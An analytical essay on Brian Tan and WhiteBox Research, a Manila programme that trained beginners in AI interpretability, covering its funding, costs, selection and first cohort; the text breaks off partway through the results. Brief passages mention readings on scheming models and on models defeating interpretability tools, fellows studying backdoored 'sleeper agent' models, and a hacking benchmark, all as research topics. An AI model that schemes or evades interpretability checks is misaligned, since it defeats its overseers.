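# Brian Tan's case for training AI safety researchers in the Philippines and Southeast Asia

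## Who Brian Tan is and how his view changed

Brian Tan is a Filipino community organiser and one of the three founders of WhiteBox Research, a Manila non-profit that trained beginners for AI safety research. He and his co-founders argued that Southeast Asia has technical talent the field does not reach, that training it in Manila is cheap, and that the field needs centres outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Earlier, in 2020, Tan believed that only "a select few" Filipinos could do this work, and he expected them to study abroad for it.

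### AI safety, its hubs and effective altruism

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them act as their developers intend (alignment), and study how they work inside. Policy researchers work on laws, standards and company commitments. The Center for AI Safety works on "high-consequence, societal-scale risks posed by AI", according to its *Research Projects* page, and runs field-building as a separate line of work. Tan has spent most of his career on field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training, connecting or funding them.

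AI safety jobs and mentors are concentrated in a few cities, or hubs. In its August 2026 advert for recruiters, *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours preferred people in London, Washington DC or the Bay Area, where many of the employers it helps are based. Training happens in much the same places. MATS, a well-known research fellowship, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2025). Goodfire (2025), a company that studies how AI models work internally, asked the fellows it recruited that autumn to work full-time and in person in San Francisco.

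Computing costs probably add to the pull. The Center for AI Safety explains in *Compute Cluster* that safety research often needs cutting-edge models, which are so expensive to run that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced work. That favours people who work for the companies that own the models, the largest of which are based in San Francisco and London. The Center lends out processors for free to offset the problem. This can help a researcher in Manila as much as one in Berkeley, but it does not provide mentorship.

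Tan encountered all this through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and reason, how to do the most good. Many of them rank the risks of advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems, and the movement has supplied much of AI safety's early money and recruits. WhiteBox's main funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, has links to the movement, as does 80,000 Hours, which publishes "problem profiles" that rank causes and advise readers on careers in them. Manifund's *Mapping the most neglected high impact opportunities in the Philippines*, a 2026 funding proposal, says that Filipino members have usually started from those global profiles when looking for causes to work on, and suggests that this habit may leave blind spots. Tan's first article on AI safety also started from those profiles.

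### From product design to field-building

Tan writes in *How I learned about EA and how EA Philippines started* that he became interested in effective altruism in 2017. He was helping to organise a three-day careers conference for Filipino students when a friend sent him a link to the 80,000 Hours website, and he read the entire career guide. Nobody he talked to shared his enthusiasm, so he did little about it. He read the guide again in mid-2018, before his final year at Ateneo de Manila University. In August he searched Facebook for an effective altruism group in the Philippines and found none. By October, Kate Lupango was running a page alone, with about 40 likes. Tan, Lupango and Tanya Quijano began holding events together, and the group became EA Philippines.

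He then worked as a designer for about a year and a half. His older forum profile lists a job as senior product designer at First Circle, a financial technology company in Manila. In 2021, a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups around the world, let him organise EA Philippines full-time. That December he became a contractor for the Centre, where he supported groups in other countries for two years.

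By 2023 he wanted to move from that job into AI safety, and he said so in WhiteBox Research's founding proposal (2023), *Training Exclusively for Mechanistic Interpretability*. He wrote it with Clark Urzo, a part-time independent alignment researcher, and Kriz Tahimic, a fourth-year computer science student. They posted it on Manifund, a website where donors comment on funding requests and fund them. WhiteBox dates its founding to August 2023. Renan Araujo, who had money to distribute through Manifund, gave $12,000, and in November the Long-Term Future Fund approved $61,460.

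Urzo and Tahimic handled the curriculum and teaching, while Tan handled marketing, operations and project management. He said he had read most of the material up to the third week of an introductory alignment course and was starting on the prerequisites for interpretability. This division of labour matters because most of the case attributed to Tan appears in joint proposals, where "we" means the team. Tan posted a reply on the need for more hubs from his own account, but it was marked as "written mainly by Clark". He speaks for himself in the biographical notes, the 2020 post and his shorter comments.

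Tahimic left the founding team in early 2024 because of ill health, and Kyle Reynoso, a machine learning engineer who had joined as a teaching assistant that February, took over part of the work. In September 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund approved another $93,200 for a second cohort, as Tan reported to his Manifund donors. Tan moved to London in 2025 to work at Arcadia Impact, which runs training and career projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*.

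He still works in field-building, but now on hiring, as a Headhunting Product Specialist at 80,000 Hours. Employers describe a vacancy, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a headhunter refines the list. De Santis writes in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, and that in one recent quarter it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. Someone with his job title runs some searches but spends most of their time improving the system.

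It is less clear what happened to WhiteBox. Tan now writes that it "aimed" to develop more interpretability and safety researchers in Asia, whereas he wrote "aims" in his older LessWrong profile. Reynoso's biography for AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk* also lists his WhiteBox post as a previous one. Neither man says that the organisation closed. In his final reports to donors, Tan wrote of "progress so far" in the second cohort.

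### The 2020 article

Tan first wrote down a view on Filipinos and AI safety in April 2020, in a draft article on the question "Can Filipinos help solve the problem of AI safety?" The draft was part of an EA Philippines project to identify high-impact careers for Filipinos. The group had also written a profile of local poverty and planned others on farm animal welfare and mental health. Tan used *Feedback Request on EA Philippines' Career Advice Research for Technical AI Safety* (2020) to ask people in the field to criticise the draft. The EA Forum's *Philippines* listing dates the request to 3 October 2020.

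In the April draft, Tan called AI safety a very pressing problem but did not recommend it as a career. He thought a Filipino would need a PhD in computer science or machine learning from a top university abroad to become a technical safety researcher or engineer, and he had never found or heard of a Filipino with a computer science PhD from abroad.

Then he found three Filipinos on LinkedIn who were taking such degrees or had finished them. He had not yet been in touch with any of them, but finding them was enough for him to write that "a select few Filipinos can be technical AI safety researchers and engineers". He planned to reframe the article more positively, for Filipinos who could study and work abroad in machine learning or were already doing so.

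Tan revised his view only slightly, and on little evidence. Three LinkedIn profiles show that Filipinos can get into doctoral programmes abroad, but Tan said he still had to find out whether any of the three people knew or cared about AI safety. He also kept assuming that the career required a doctorate, which was the more doubtful half of the argument.

He acknowledged that he had written the draft without interviewing any experts, and that the only feedback so far came from a few EA Philippines members who were not AI professionals. He and a friend planned to interview a leading local AI professor, who had written a book on deep learning but did not know the safety field, and one to three of the people with doctorates. They planned to ask, among other things, whether a person could contribute to technical safety research while working in the Philippines.

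He put much the same question to the forum. Two of his seven requests concerned the draft itself: what was unclear, misleading or false in it, and what it lacked. The other five were about place and career:

- Which countries had organisations working on AI safety research, apart from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Singapore?
- Could a researcher contribute from outside those five countries, for instance at a university?
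- Could a Filipino who was unable or unwilling to leave still contribute directly, by working remotely for a foreign organisation, doing independent research or joining a local AI firm?
- Would a Filipino have more impact in AI policy at home than in technical safety, and what did Philippine AI policy need?
- How could he tell whether a local firm's work had anything to do with safety, or would at least be useful experience for a later career in it?

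Ryan Carey, who answered most of them, thought that doing research from elsewhere was possible but difficult. In his own comments under the post, Tan wrote that most ways of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) seemed out of reach for Filipinos who could not or would not go abroad. The two exceptions he tentatively named were campaigning for nuclear power in the Philippines, to limit climate change, and becoming a local expert on epidemics or biosecurity. He did not list technical AI safety as something Filipinos could do from home.

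Researchers in Manila have since taken up the policy question. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) reports that AI Safety Diliman, a new training group at the University of the Philippines, scheduled a presentation of research projects on Philippine AI governance for May 2026.

### What had changed by 2023

The 2023 founding proposal is based on a different view of how people enter the field. The team planned to teach 10 to 15 participants for eight weeks in or near a top university in Metro Manila, then have them work on open research problems. After nine months, they wanted at least three people besides themselves to be able to do serious research. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, and none of the three founders listed one. The long-term goal was a "thriving alignment hub in Southeast Asia".

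Tan does not mention his 2020 view in the proposal or explain there why he dropped it, so the causes suggested here are inferred from what had changed around him.

One change was the growth of short training programmes. The team could cite BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course, ML4Good from the French group EffiSciences, Redwood Research's interpretability programme REMIX, and MATS. The founders had done some of this training themselves. Urzo had attended the virtual workshops of the winter 2022 MATS cohort and led discussions in a 2023 introductory course, and Tahimic had also completed an introductory course. Callum McDougall, co-founder of a technical training programme called ARENA, had agreed to advise them. In 2020 Tan had seen a doctorate of several years as the way into the field. The new programmes offered a first step that took weeks, and a team could try to copy one in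 Manila.

The choice of subject, mechanistic interpretability, made it even easier to start. This field studies what the internal parts of a neural network compute and how they produce its behaviour. A network's abilities come from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, so its makers cannot read its code to learn why it gives a certain answer. An interpretability researcher might switch off one component of a small model, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The result comes quickly and a beginner can learn from it, which is what the team meant when they wrote that the area's "tight feedback loops" made it "a uniquely accessible way to approach alignment". The researcher Neel Nanda had also published a list of 200 concrete open problems suitable for newcomers, which could serve as exercises.

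That judgement reflects its time, and a founder choosing an entry point for beginners today would face a different field. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more directly practical problems, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, including McDougall, explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully understand how models work, has made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift over the past year towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

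By 2023 Tan also knew more people. In 2020 he could point to only three strangers on LinkedIn. In his biographical note in the 2023 proposal, he wrote that at least 12 people in EA Philippines had a strong interest in AI safety, and that he had played a "minor but helpful role" in five people's paths into the field. The 12 included both his co-founders, and a strong interest is well short of a research job. Still, he could reach these people, and a training programme needs such a group to start from.

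One of the 12, Ayrton San Joaquin, shows how far the old assumption about doctorates had weakened. He had been a teaching assistant at the Center for AI Safety and later joined AI Standards Lab, where he helped write safety standards to support the European Union's AI Act. The announcement for a talk he gave with WhiteBox, *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*, lists his degree as a bachelor's in data science. He earned it at Yale-NUS College in Singapore, then spent a year at the French national research centre. His career is good evidence that a Filipino can work in AI safety without a PhD, but it doesn't show that a Filipino can get there without leaving the country.

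The founders were still as selective as Tan had been in 2020. They wanted "a highly selected cohort" and planned to recruit it from mathematics olympiad contestants and students at the country's best science schools. But they no longer expected these people to go abroad before they could begin.

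## The talent and cost arguments

To fill such a cohort, the founders needed able people in Manila whom nobody else was training. In its 2024 funding proposal, WhiteBox Research argued that Southeast Asia as a whole has plenty of them. The argument is the team's rather than Tan's alone, and it is short:

1. About 700 million people live in Southeast Asia.
2. The region has "barely any other AI safety upskilling programs".
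3. So a lot of its talent "remains untapped and unserved".

The third statement follows from the first two only if enough of the 700 million have the ability and schooling for this work, online courses and foreign universities are missing them, and a programme in Manila can reach them. The fellowship met in person every Saturday, so it could reach few people outside the city. Its first two rounds drew on the Manila area, which holds a small part of the 700 million. The team planned to open it to the rest of the region only in a third round, from June 2025, perhaps by flying people in for a bootcamp of two to four weeks.

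The team also cited the region's "high geopolitical relevance". That may be a reason to train policy researchers there, but it has little to do with how many people in the region could become interpretability researchers.

### What the population figure leaves out

Population is a poor guide to where the well-prepared students are. Singapore has only about six million people, yet its team came fourth of 117 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Singapore's Ministry of Education in *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (2026). Vietnam came fifth with 168 points, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). The IMO ranks the Philippines 54th, with 98 points, one silver medal and two bronze. The country came 50th in 2024 and 66th of 110 in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Filipino students bag awards at 66th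 Int'l Mathematical Olympiad in Australia* (2025).

The informatics olympiad, a programming contest, tests skills closer to what the fellowship needed, and Vietnam is far ahead of the Philippines there too. A funder looking only for medallists would start in Singapore or Hanoi. Vietnam won one gold and two silver medals in 2026, which put it among the top eight teams, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam enters top eight at 2026 International Informatics Olympiad* (2026). The International Olympiad in Informatics lists 22 gold, 53 silver and 55 bronze medals for Vietnam since 1989. The Philippines first took part in 2015 and had won four silver and 14 bronze medals by 2024, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines wins 3 awards at 36th International Olympiad in Informatics in Egypt*.

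Olympiads measure only a handful of students per country, though, and they reward national coaching as well as ability. The Philippines first competed in the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, and all four Filipino contestants won medals (one silver and three bronze). They had received ten months of bootcamps and other support from a centre at Ateneo de Manila, Tan's old university, which suggests how much coaching can help. In AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026), the organisers presented the result as proof that Filipino talent can "immediately compete at the highest level". That overstates the result, since 220 of the 466 contestants won a medal and a bronze can mean a place near the middle. The result still gives decent support to the team's view that able Filipinos lack training more than ability.

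Graduate numbers are weaker evidence for the talent argument. About 47,466 people graduated in engineering and technology in the Philippines in 2021/22, nearly twice as many as the year before, according to Statista's *Number of higher education graduates of engineering and tech in the Philippines* (2024). The category includes much more than computing. If one in a thousand of these graduates could do interpretability research, each year would produce about 47 candidates, enough for three or four cohorts of WhiteBox's size. At one in ten thousand, there would be fewer than five. The talent argument depends on which rate is closer to the truth, and nobody knows which is.

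The second premise is out of date, because "barely any" is no longer a fair description of the region. When the founders first asked for money in 2023, their first funder, Renan Araujo, did not know of any other group trying to fill the gap either. Since then, a Singapore AI Safety Hub has appeared. It trains people, funds early research and briefs civil servants, according to the EA Forum user raymundbermejo, who helps run it. In Manila, AI Safety Diliman has put a first group through an "AI Governance Accelerator". Manila Bulletin describes projects on public discourse, labour and law, so the accelerator does not replace technical training.

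### The 53 applicants

The most direct evidence comes from the team's own recruitment. Fifty-three people applied to the first cohort and the team admitted 13, or about 25%, slightly exceeding its targets of 50 and 12. They were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 21. According to WhiteBox Research, they included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a 19-year-old who had just raised money for a start-up, and a master's student who had won a gold medal for chemistry research in high school. Another spoke fluent Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic.

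Applicants went through three stages:

- **Puzzles and essays.** The puzzles were Bongard problems, which show two sets of simple drawings and ask for the rule that separates them. The essay questions covered two texts on alignment. One, by Ajeya Cotra, compares a model that sincerely does what people want with one that only seeks approval and one that schemes. The other, by Lee Sharkey, is about how a model might defeat interpretability tools.
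- **Coding.** The team chose problems that were tricky to solve even with the help of GPT-4, then a leading model.
- **Interview.** This was unstructured and followed the style of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast.

The first stage gives little advantage to people who already know machine learning, and the team chose "less experienced but high-potential participants" over some applicants with more background in the subject. The choice fits a theory of untapped talent, but it meant that the team had to spend more of the course on prerequisites and expected to leave much of the interpretability to the research phase.

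The 13 admissions show that Manila could supply about a dozen people who passed the team's own tests, but they are weak evidence of how common such people are. The 25% admission rate depends mainly on how many places the team had. The 53 applicants were also not a random sample. The team had spent about a month on marketing and community building, and four of the 13 had attended its online careers event, which drew around 27 people. Even with a random sample of 53, the share who could pass might be anywhere from about 15% to 38%. Applicants to a programme in Berkeley or London did not sit the same tests, so there is no way to tell how the two groups compare.

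The olympiad medallist is the most striking admission and the hardest to interpret. If the medal was for the Philippines, which won four silvers in ten years, the fellowship had attracted one of a very small group. But universities and employers look for such people too. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, for instance, considers AI olympiad medals in admissions and scholarships, according to AlphaGalileo. A medallist who has not been recruited into AI safety may still have plenty of other offers, and might have found the field without the fellowship. The fellowship probably makes more difference to clever students without medals, but they are harder to identify.

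### Renan Araujo's objection

Araujo argued against the project in the same comment that announced his funding for it. He feared that the team would find too few strong candidates and that the money might do more for people near the established hubs. He thought this applied to every attempt to build the field outside the hubs. He had some relevant experience, having spent a year and a half looking for talented students in Brazil through a project called Condor Camp.

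He made the grant anyway, mainly for the information. The field had tried few programmes like this one, and many talented people could not easily get to the main hubs, for example because of visas, so the programme might easily find some of them. A $12,000 grant that is likely to fail can still be worth making if the result would change where much larger sums go later, and even a failed cohort in Manila could have kept someone from funding five more.

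That reasoning seems right, but the experiment could settle only part of his worry. It showed that enough people would apply and pass a demanding selection process. It couldn't show whether the same money would have done more near a hub, because the project had no similar group trained there for comparison.

The fear of scarcity is also fairly easy to reconcile with the talent argument. Tan thought in 2020 that only a select few Filipinos could do this work, but a programme that admits 13 people a year needs only a select few. Scarcity becomes a problem if the team wants to repeat the programme every year or build the "thriving" community in its long-term plans. Recruiting from a wider area would help. Ryan Carey made a similar point in 2020 when he replied to Tan's request for feedback. He said the Philippines had only about 1% of the people outside the English-speaking and EU countries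 for whom such career advice would be relevant, so it might be better to write for all of them.

### Whether the field lacks beginners

A programme can find talented beginners and still add little if the field already has enough of them. Gaurav Yadav, another commenter on the 2023 proposal, was 60% sure that interpretability was already "slightly saturated", while the founders had called Neel Nanda's open problems "highly neglected". Both can be true, because researchers in a crowded field may not work on a list of practice problems. But in that case, solving those problems is weak evidence that the field needs the person who solved them.

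The Long-Term Future Fund moved closer to Yadav's view. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability grants because funding and hiring in the area had become less neglected. They called the change mild to moderate. The fund was already selective, accepting 19.3% of the 825 applications it received in those 11 months. It still approved a larger grant for WhiteBox's second cohort that September, so its managers evidently thought training beginners in Manila met its standard.

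Mentors looked scarcer. Araujo expected finding experienced mentors to be the main challenge, and Yadav pointed out that only one team member seemed to have any formal experience in interpretability, for a planned group of 10 to 15. The team replied that it would find a research adviser and that its staff would eventually learn to do the advising themselves. In spring 2024 it was still looking for two to four outside mentors, each to meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week. Ten fellows would need only about four to eight hours of mentors' time a week in total, but every programme for newcomers is asking the same people.

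By 2025, programmes in the hubs were organising themselves around this shortage of mentors. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, used to select its fellows first and match them with mentors later. Its *Applications open* (2025) announced a "mentor-first approach", in which applicants apply to particular researchers. Mentor supply looked better at PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. Its *Retrospective* reports that eight of nine mentors in the 2024 round were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. PIBBSS wanted to improve support for fellows after the programme ended, which suggests a second gap, between training and a job.

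However, the field can absorb many new people when a rich company supplies the mentors and money. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its own fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. It has also brought in mentors from a wider range of research areas. But the programme recruits engineers and researchers, who are usually well ahead of a 21-year-old still learning the prerequisites. Employers are clearly short of some kinds of candidate, since so many of them turn to the headhunters Tan now works with at 80,000 Hours. Even that service's long list of candidates apparently doesn't fill the vacancies by itself.

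On balance, this evidence weakens the case for training more people to beginner level as an end in itself. It is compatible with a programme that prepares a few beginners well enough for a mentor or employer elsewhere to want them, which is how the team described the fellowship's purpose.

### What the first cohort cost

The founders also argued that Manila is cheap. In 2023 they wrote that a furnished one-bedroom flat there cost $250 to $400 a month, that people speak English and that visa rules are lax. An AI safety researcher could therefore "work comfortably for far longer with the same amount of funding", and someone who could not afford London or Berkeley might come to Manila instead.

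Three grants totaling $84,000 paid for most of the first cohort: $12,420 through Manifund, $61,460 from the Long-Term Future Fund in November 2023, and a further $10,120 from the same fund. That is about $6,460 for each of the 13 people admitted, or $8,400 for each of the ten who reached the research phase.

The records agree on the main amounts, with one discrepancy too small to matter here. The Manifund total consists of Araujo's $12,000 and four small donations. Tan reported spending $8,836.55 of it on salaries and the rest on running costs such as a retreat, rooms and food. He also confirmed that two Long-Term Future Fund grants covered the rest of the cohort. In the 2024 proposal, the team put its fundraising from the two sources in late 2023 at $72,490, which is $1,390 less than the sum of the first two grants, and did not explain the difference. Even without the $10,120 grant, the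 funding would come to about $7,390 for each fellow in the research phase.

The fellowship was cheap because its staff cost less than they would in a hub and because it did not pay fellows' living costs. The fellows trained part-time, and each one who finished received an honorarium of 10,000 pesos, about $178. Low rents explain little of the fellowship's low cost, though they matter to a researcher who moves to Manila on a grant.

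The founders asked for $73,460 to fund 1.9 full-time equivalents (1.0 is one person working full time) for nine months, or about $4,300 per full-time person per month, including running costs. In the same period the Long-Term Future Fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering the field, for a year of 1.25 full-time equivalents, or about $6,600 per full-time person per month. On this one rough comparison the Manila team was about a third cheaper, a useful saving but much smaller than the difference in rents would lead one to expect. Part of the reason may be that the fund often offers roughly 70% of what it expects a person would earn in industry, so lower local pay means smaller grants.

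Other programmes spend heavily on supporting their students. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places on a three-month fellowship at $3,000 a month, plus flights and accommodation. Although Cape Town is not a hub, the stipend alone comes to $9,000 per person, more than WhiteBox spent in total on each fellow in the research phase.

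A hub would cost even more. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund was paying one independent researcher $40,000 every six months. At that rate, 12 full-time weeks, the length of the MATS programme in Berkeley, would cost about $18,500 per person in living support, not counting teaching, housing or office space. This is an estimate, not MATS's actual budget, and a trainee might well accept less than an established researcher.

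Even so, the comparison overstates Manila's cost advantage, because WhiteBox's fellows work fewer hours. They put in 10 to 15 hours a week for about 24 weeks, or 240 to 360 hours in total, while someone working full-time for 12 weeks puts in about 480. The cost per hour is roughly $23 to $35 in Manila and $39 in the hub estimate, though the hub figure excludes the cost of teaching. A part-time course without stipends would also be fairly cheap in London.

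It is also unclear whether the cost per person was going to fall. A second cohort would need less curriculum design and staff learning, which the first grants had paid for. But its main grant was $93,200, partly because the team wanted more staff time. If the team met its target of at least ten people finishing the research phase, that would be at most $9,320 each.

### Cost per researcher

For a funder who wants more safety research, the relevant figure is the cost per researcher, which can be high even when the cost per trainee is low. It is the programme's total cost divided by the number of people who become researchers because of it. If the first cohort produced one such researcher, the cost was $84,000. If it produced three, the number the founders had aimed for in 2023, the cost was $28,000 each. A hub programme that spent $40,000 per trainee, and turned half of them into researchers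 who would not otherwise have become one, would spend $80,000 per researcher. Which programme costs less per researcher therefore depends almost entirely on what fellows went on to do and what they would have done without the fellowship.

The Manila figure also leaves out the cost of later training. The founders' example of success was a fellow getting into MATS, and in 2024 they aimed to have at least one fellow accepted into a further research fellowship, role or grant. When a fellow goes on to a hub programme, the field pays for both the Manila training and the hub training. The fellowship saves money overall only if it finds people the hub programmes would have missed, or if it prepares fellows well enough that more of them succeed in those programmes.

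## How the Manila fellowship worked and what it produced

WhiteBox Research ran its first fellowship in 2024. Fellows trained from 24 February to 11 May in a phase the team called the Trials, and those who did well went on to guided research in the Proving Ground from 1 June to 31 August. Fellows spent 10 to 15 hours a week on the program, eight of them together on Saturdays. Those who finished received the 10,000-peso honorarium.

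### Two months of training

The team used a "flipped classroom", in which students read or watch the material at home and spend class time on exercises, with a teacher nearby in case they get stuck. The founders also planned to use mastery learning, in which a student moves on only after getting the current material right. Fellows had two to seven hours during the week to prepare and all of Saturday to work on problems.

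The method suited a small staff. In a comment on WhiteBox Research's 2023 proposal, the founders said they expected to write or collect the learning materials once and then concentrate on the exercises. Fellows submitted code and got feedback through GitHub Classroom and nbgrader, which are tools for distributing and marking programming assignments. After the first round, the team planned to automate more of the checking to speed up feedback.

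The founders taught only mechanistic interpretability because they thought having a whole group build deep expertise in one narrow area was an "underexplored strategy". Of the similar programmes they knew of, only REMIX specialised in interpretability. They hoped a narrow focus would let them beat larger programmes on quality and cost.

That is sensible for three junior people, who can learn one set of tools well but could hardly keep up with all of alignment research. The drawback is that every fellow's prospects depend on demand for one kind of work.

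### The "has" and "have" project

Near the end of the Trials, fellows formed groups for a two-day hackathon and learned to use TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models. The winning group first replicated *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a study of how a language model chooses between "a" and "an". It then used the study's methods to look for the parts of a model that choose between "has" and "have", and named its report "We has an neuron" after the study.

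GPT-2 is an early language model from OpenAI that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its layers work in sequence, and each adds something to a running set of numbers from which the model finally calculates a score for every possible next token. Many of these additions come from small units called neurons. The original study located an important one in four steps:

1. **Find a clear case.** The researchers wrote a prompt about picking an apple, after which GPT-2 Large gave "an" a 64% probability.
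2. **Look for the layer.** They compared the scores for "an" and "a" after each layer. The early layers favoured "a", and the score for "an" jumped at layer 31.
3. **Break the case.** They replaced "apple" with "lemon", and the model switched to "a".
4. **Repair one part at a time.** They ran the lemon prompt again, but overwrote one component's output with the value it had in the apple run. This is called activation patching. If the model moves back towards "an", that component matters.

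The measure of repair is a simple fraction, in which each term is the score for "an" minus the score for "a":

recovery = (patched run − lemon run) ÷ (apple run − lemon run)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Patching only neuron 892 in layer 31 gave 0.50. Patching all the neurons in that layer gave 0.49, so the others contributed nothing useful.

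For "has" and "have", a fellow could start with a pair of prompts such as "The dog" and "The dogs" and patch in the same way. One part of this problem is easier than with "a" and "an", because the choice usually depends on a subject that is already there rather than on a word the model has not written yet. WhiteBox Research did not report in its 2024 proposal which components the group found.

The project was a good exercise because a beginner could get a result in a weekend and then try to prove it wrong. But a result from one pair of prompts can mislead. When a reader asked whether the "an" task might have been chosen because it happened to work, the researchers answered that it was the first thing they had tried, in a 48-hour hackathon. They agreed that patching showed only what the neuron did in that prompt, which was why they had also checked it on about 10 million tokens of varied text.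 There, the model predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activity rose.

WhiteBox also used the study, an extended hackathon entry, as the standard for the fellows' later research. It counted work on an open problem as "substantial progress" if it was at least as rigorous as the study. That is a reasonable standard for beginners with three months, but well below what an employer would expect of a researcher.

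### Three months of research and three mentors

Ten of the 13 fellows entered the research phase. Six worked alone, each on one of Neel Nanda's concrete open problems. Two interned at Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions, on a project about dangerous cyber abilities. That project probably led to the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, which tests AI agents on 15 original hacking challenges. The remaining two studied "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only under certain conditions. They used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a model's internal activity into features that a person can understand.

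Four of the ten were not working on Nanda's list, and two were not doing interpretability. The team had allowed for this in the spring, when it wrote that promising researchers often have strong opinions about what to work on. It also called the list a way to practise the fundamentals and "not a bet" on those problems being vital to alignment.

The shortage of mentors mattered most in this phase. Gaurav Yadav feared that such a small staff might not notice mistakes early enough to correct them. Clark Urzo, who wrote most of the team's reply, said there that he expected to manage the training phase but conceded that the research phase needed more help. Under his plan, he and Kriz Tahimic would advise the students while a research adviser advised the two of them.

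Tahimic's departure weakened that plan, but by mid-2024 the team had recruited Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng as outside mentors. Neo knew the fellows' practice material firsthand, since the user clementneo had posted the original hackathon entry on the "an" neuron. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, had joined Callum McDougall as an adviser to the team.

This only partly answered Yadav's objection. At 45 minutes a week, a mentor would give roughly ten hours of help over the research phase, while a fellow would put in 130 to 195 hours. A good mentor can stop a bad project in 45 minutes, but most of the daily help still had to come from Urzo and Kyle Reynoso, who were learning the subject themselves.

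SEACrowd, a volunteer-run initiative for AI research on Southeast Asia, had the same trouble with its research apprenticeship. *Apprentice Program Retrospection* reports uneven commitment, skill gaps within teams, overstretched mentors and projects that lost momentum over a long timeline. SEACrowd responded with clearer selection, fixed milestones and outside evaluation. WhiteBox's shorter research phase and weekly Saturday sessions probably helped it avoid some of these problems.

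Yadav also doubted that "research sprints" were a good way to learn, though he was only 45% sure. Urzo replied that the aim was to explore quickly rather than to produce papers quickly. In Urzo's view, a student should split an open question into perhaps two dozen smaller ones, each answerable in one sitting, and find the dead ends quickly. This is convincing for work like the patching experiment, where a wrong guess wastes an afternoon. It is less convincing for choosing a worthwhile question, which takes judgement that a beginner does not have. The fellowship ended up giving each project three months, which moved it some way towards Yadav's view.

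### An inexperienced team and the capabilities risk

Renan Araujo was more broadly concerned that the staff, none of whom had run a similar programme, might not be able to run a whole organisation or follow through on their plans. He funded them partly because he found Tan organised and competent, and partly because running the programme could turn them into the experienced people the region lacked. The team filled the cohort, raised more money and completed the training phase roughly as planned. These results support his decision on practical grounds, but they are little evidence of the quality of the research supervision.

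He also worried that some trainees would end up making AI more capable instead of safer. Interpretability research, which studies how a network produces its answers, may help someone find a dangerous behaviour, but it may also help them build a stronger network. Araujo thought the team understood the problem, and that AI was already so well known that one course in Manila would make little difference.

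The founders' main defence was that they expected people suited to alignment research to be persuaded eventually by the strength of the safety arguments, provided the team was patient and allowed open discussion. They also refused to support anyone who wanted to do explicit capabilities research, and in 2023 they promised a policy on hazardous information, with expulsion for repeat offenders.

Araujo has the better argument. A fellow can accept every safety argument and still take a well-paid job improving models, and WhiteBox could only refuse to help. But a programmer good enough to pass the selection tests could have found such a job without the fellowship. A dozen beginners were unlikely to add much to AI capabilities either way.

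### Interpretability after 2023

Urzo's reply did not address Yadav's remaining objection, that interpretability was already somewhat crowded. Some later evidence on the founders' claim that Nanda's problems were neglected comes from *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. When the market opened in July 2023, 12 of the 200 problems had recorded work. It resolved at 14%, or about 28 problems, for the start of 2025.

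The founders were therefore right that few people were working through the list, or at least that few recorded doing so. But researchers can neglect a problem because they no longer find it interesting. In August 2025, Nanda told applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that his research interests "have changed a fair bit", and gave them a new list of problems. That fits the shift towards more practical work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

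Research in mechanistic interpretability continues, and the basic science is unfinished. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must still solve many problems before the field delivers most of its benefits. Sharkey advised WhiteBox, and Nanda is a co-author of the paper. Researchers are also still checking whether their tools find what is actually inside a model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a network in which only a fixed number of neurons can be active at once. Its developers know which neurons the network uses, so they can test whether methods such as sparse autoencoders recover them.

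This suggests that the subject was a reasonable choice for a programme like WhiteBox in 2023, but would be a poor permanent specialism. Learning to form a hypothesis about a model and test it quickly is useful in most safety research, but a curriculum built around a list from December 2022 would need replacing. The team seems to have noticed this early. In mid-2024 it was considering training some fellows in evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, because demand for that work was high.

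### The first cohort's results

The clearest public successes came in two Apart Research hackathons in May 2024, as WhiteBox Research reported that summer.

- **First place, AI and Democracy Hackathon, 3–6 May.** The team consisted of Reynoso, who was on WhiteBox's staff, Ivan Enclonar, who was a fellow, and Lexley Villasis, whom WhiteBox did not list as a fellow. They tested a technique for making openly available models forget hazardous information, and won $1,000.
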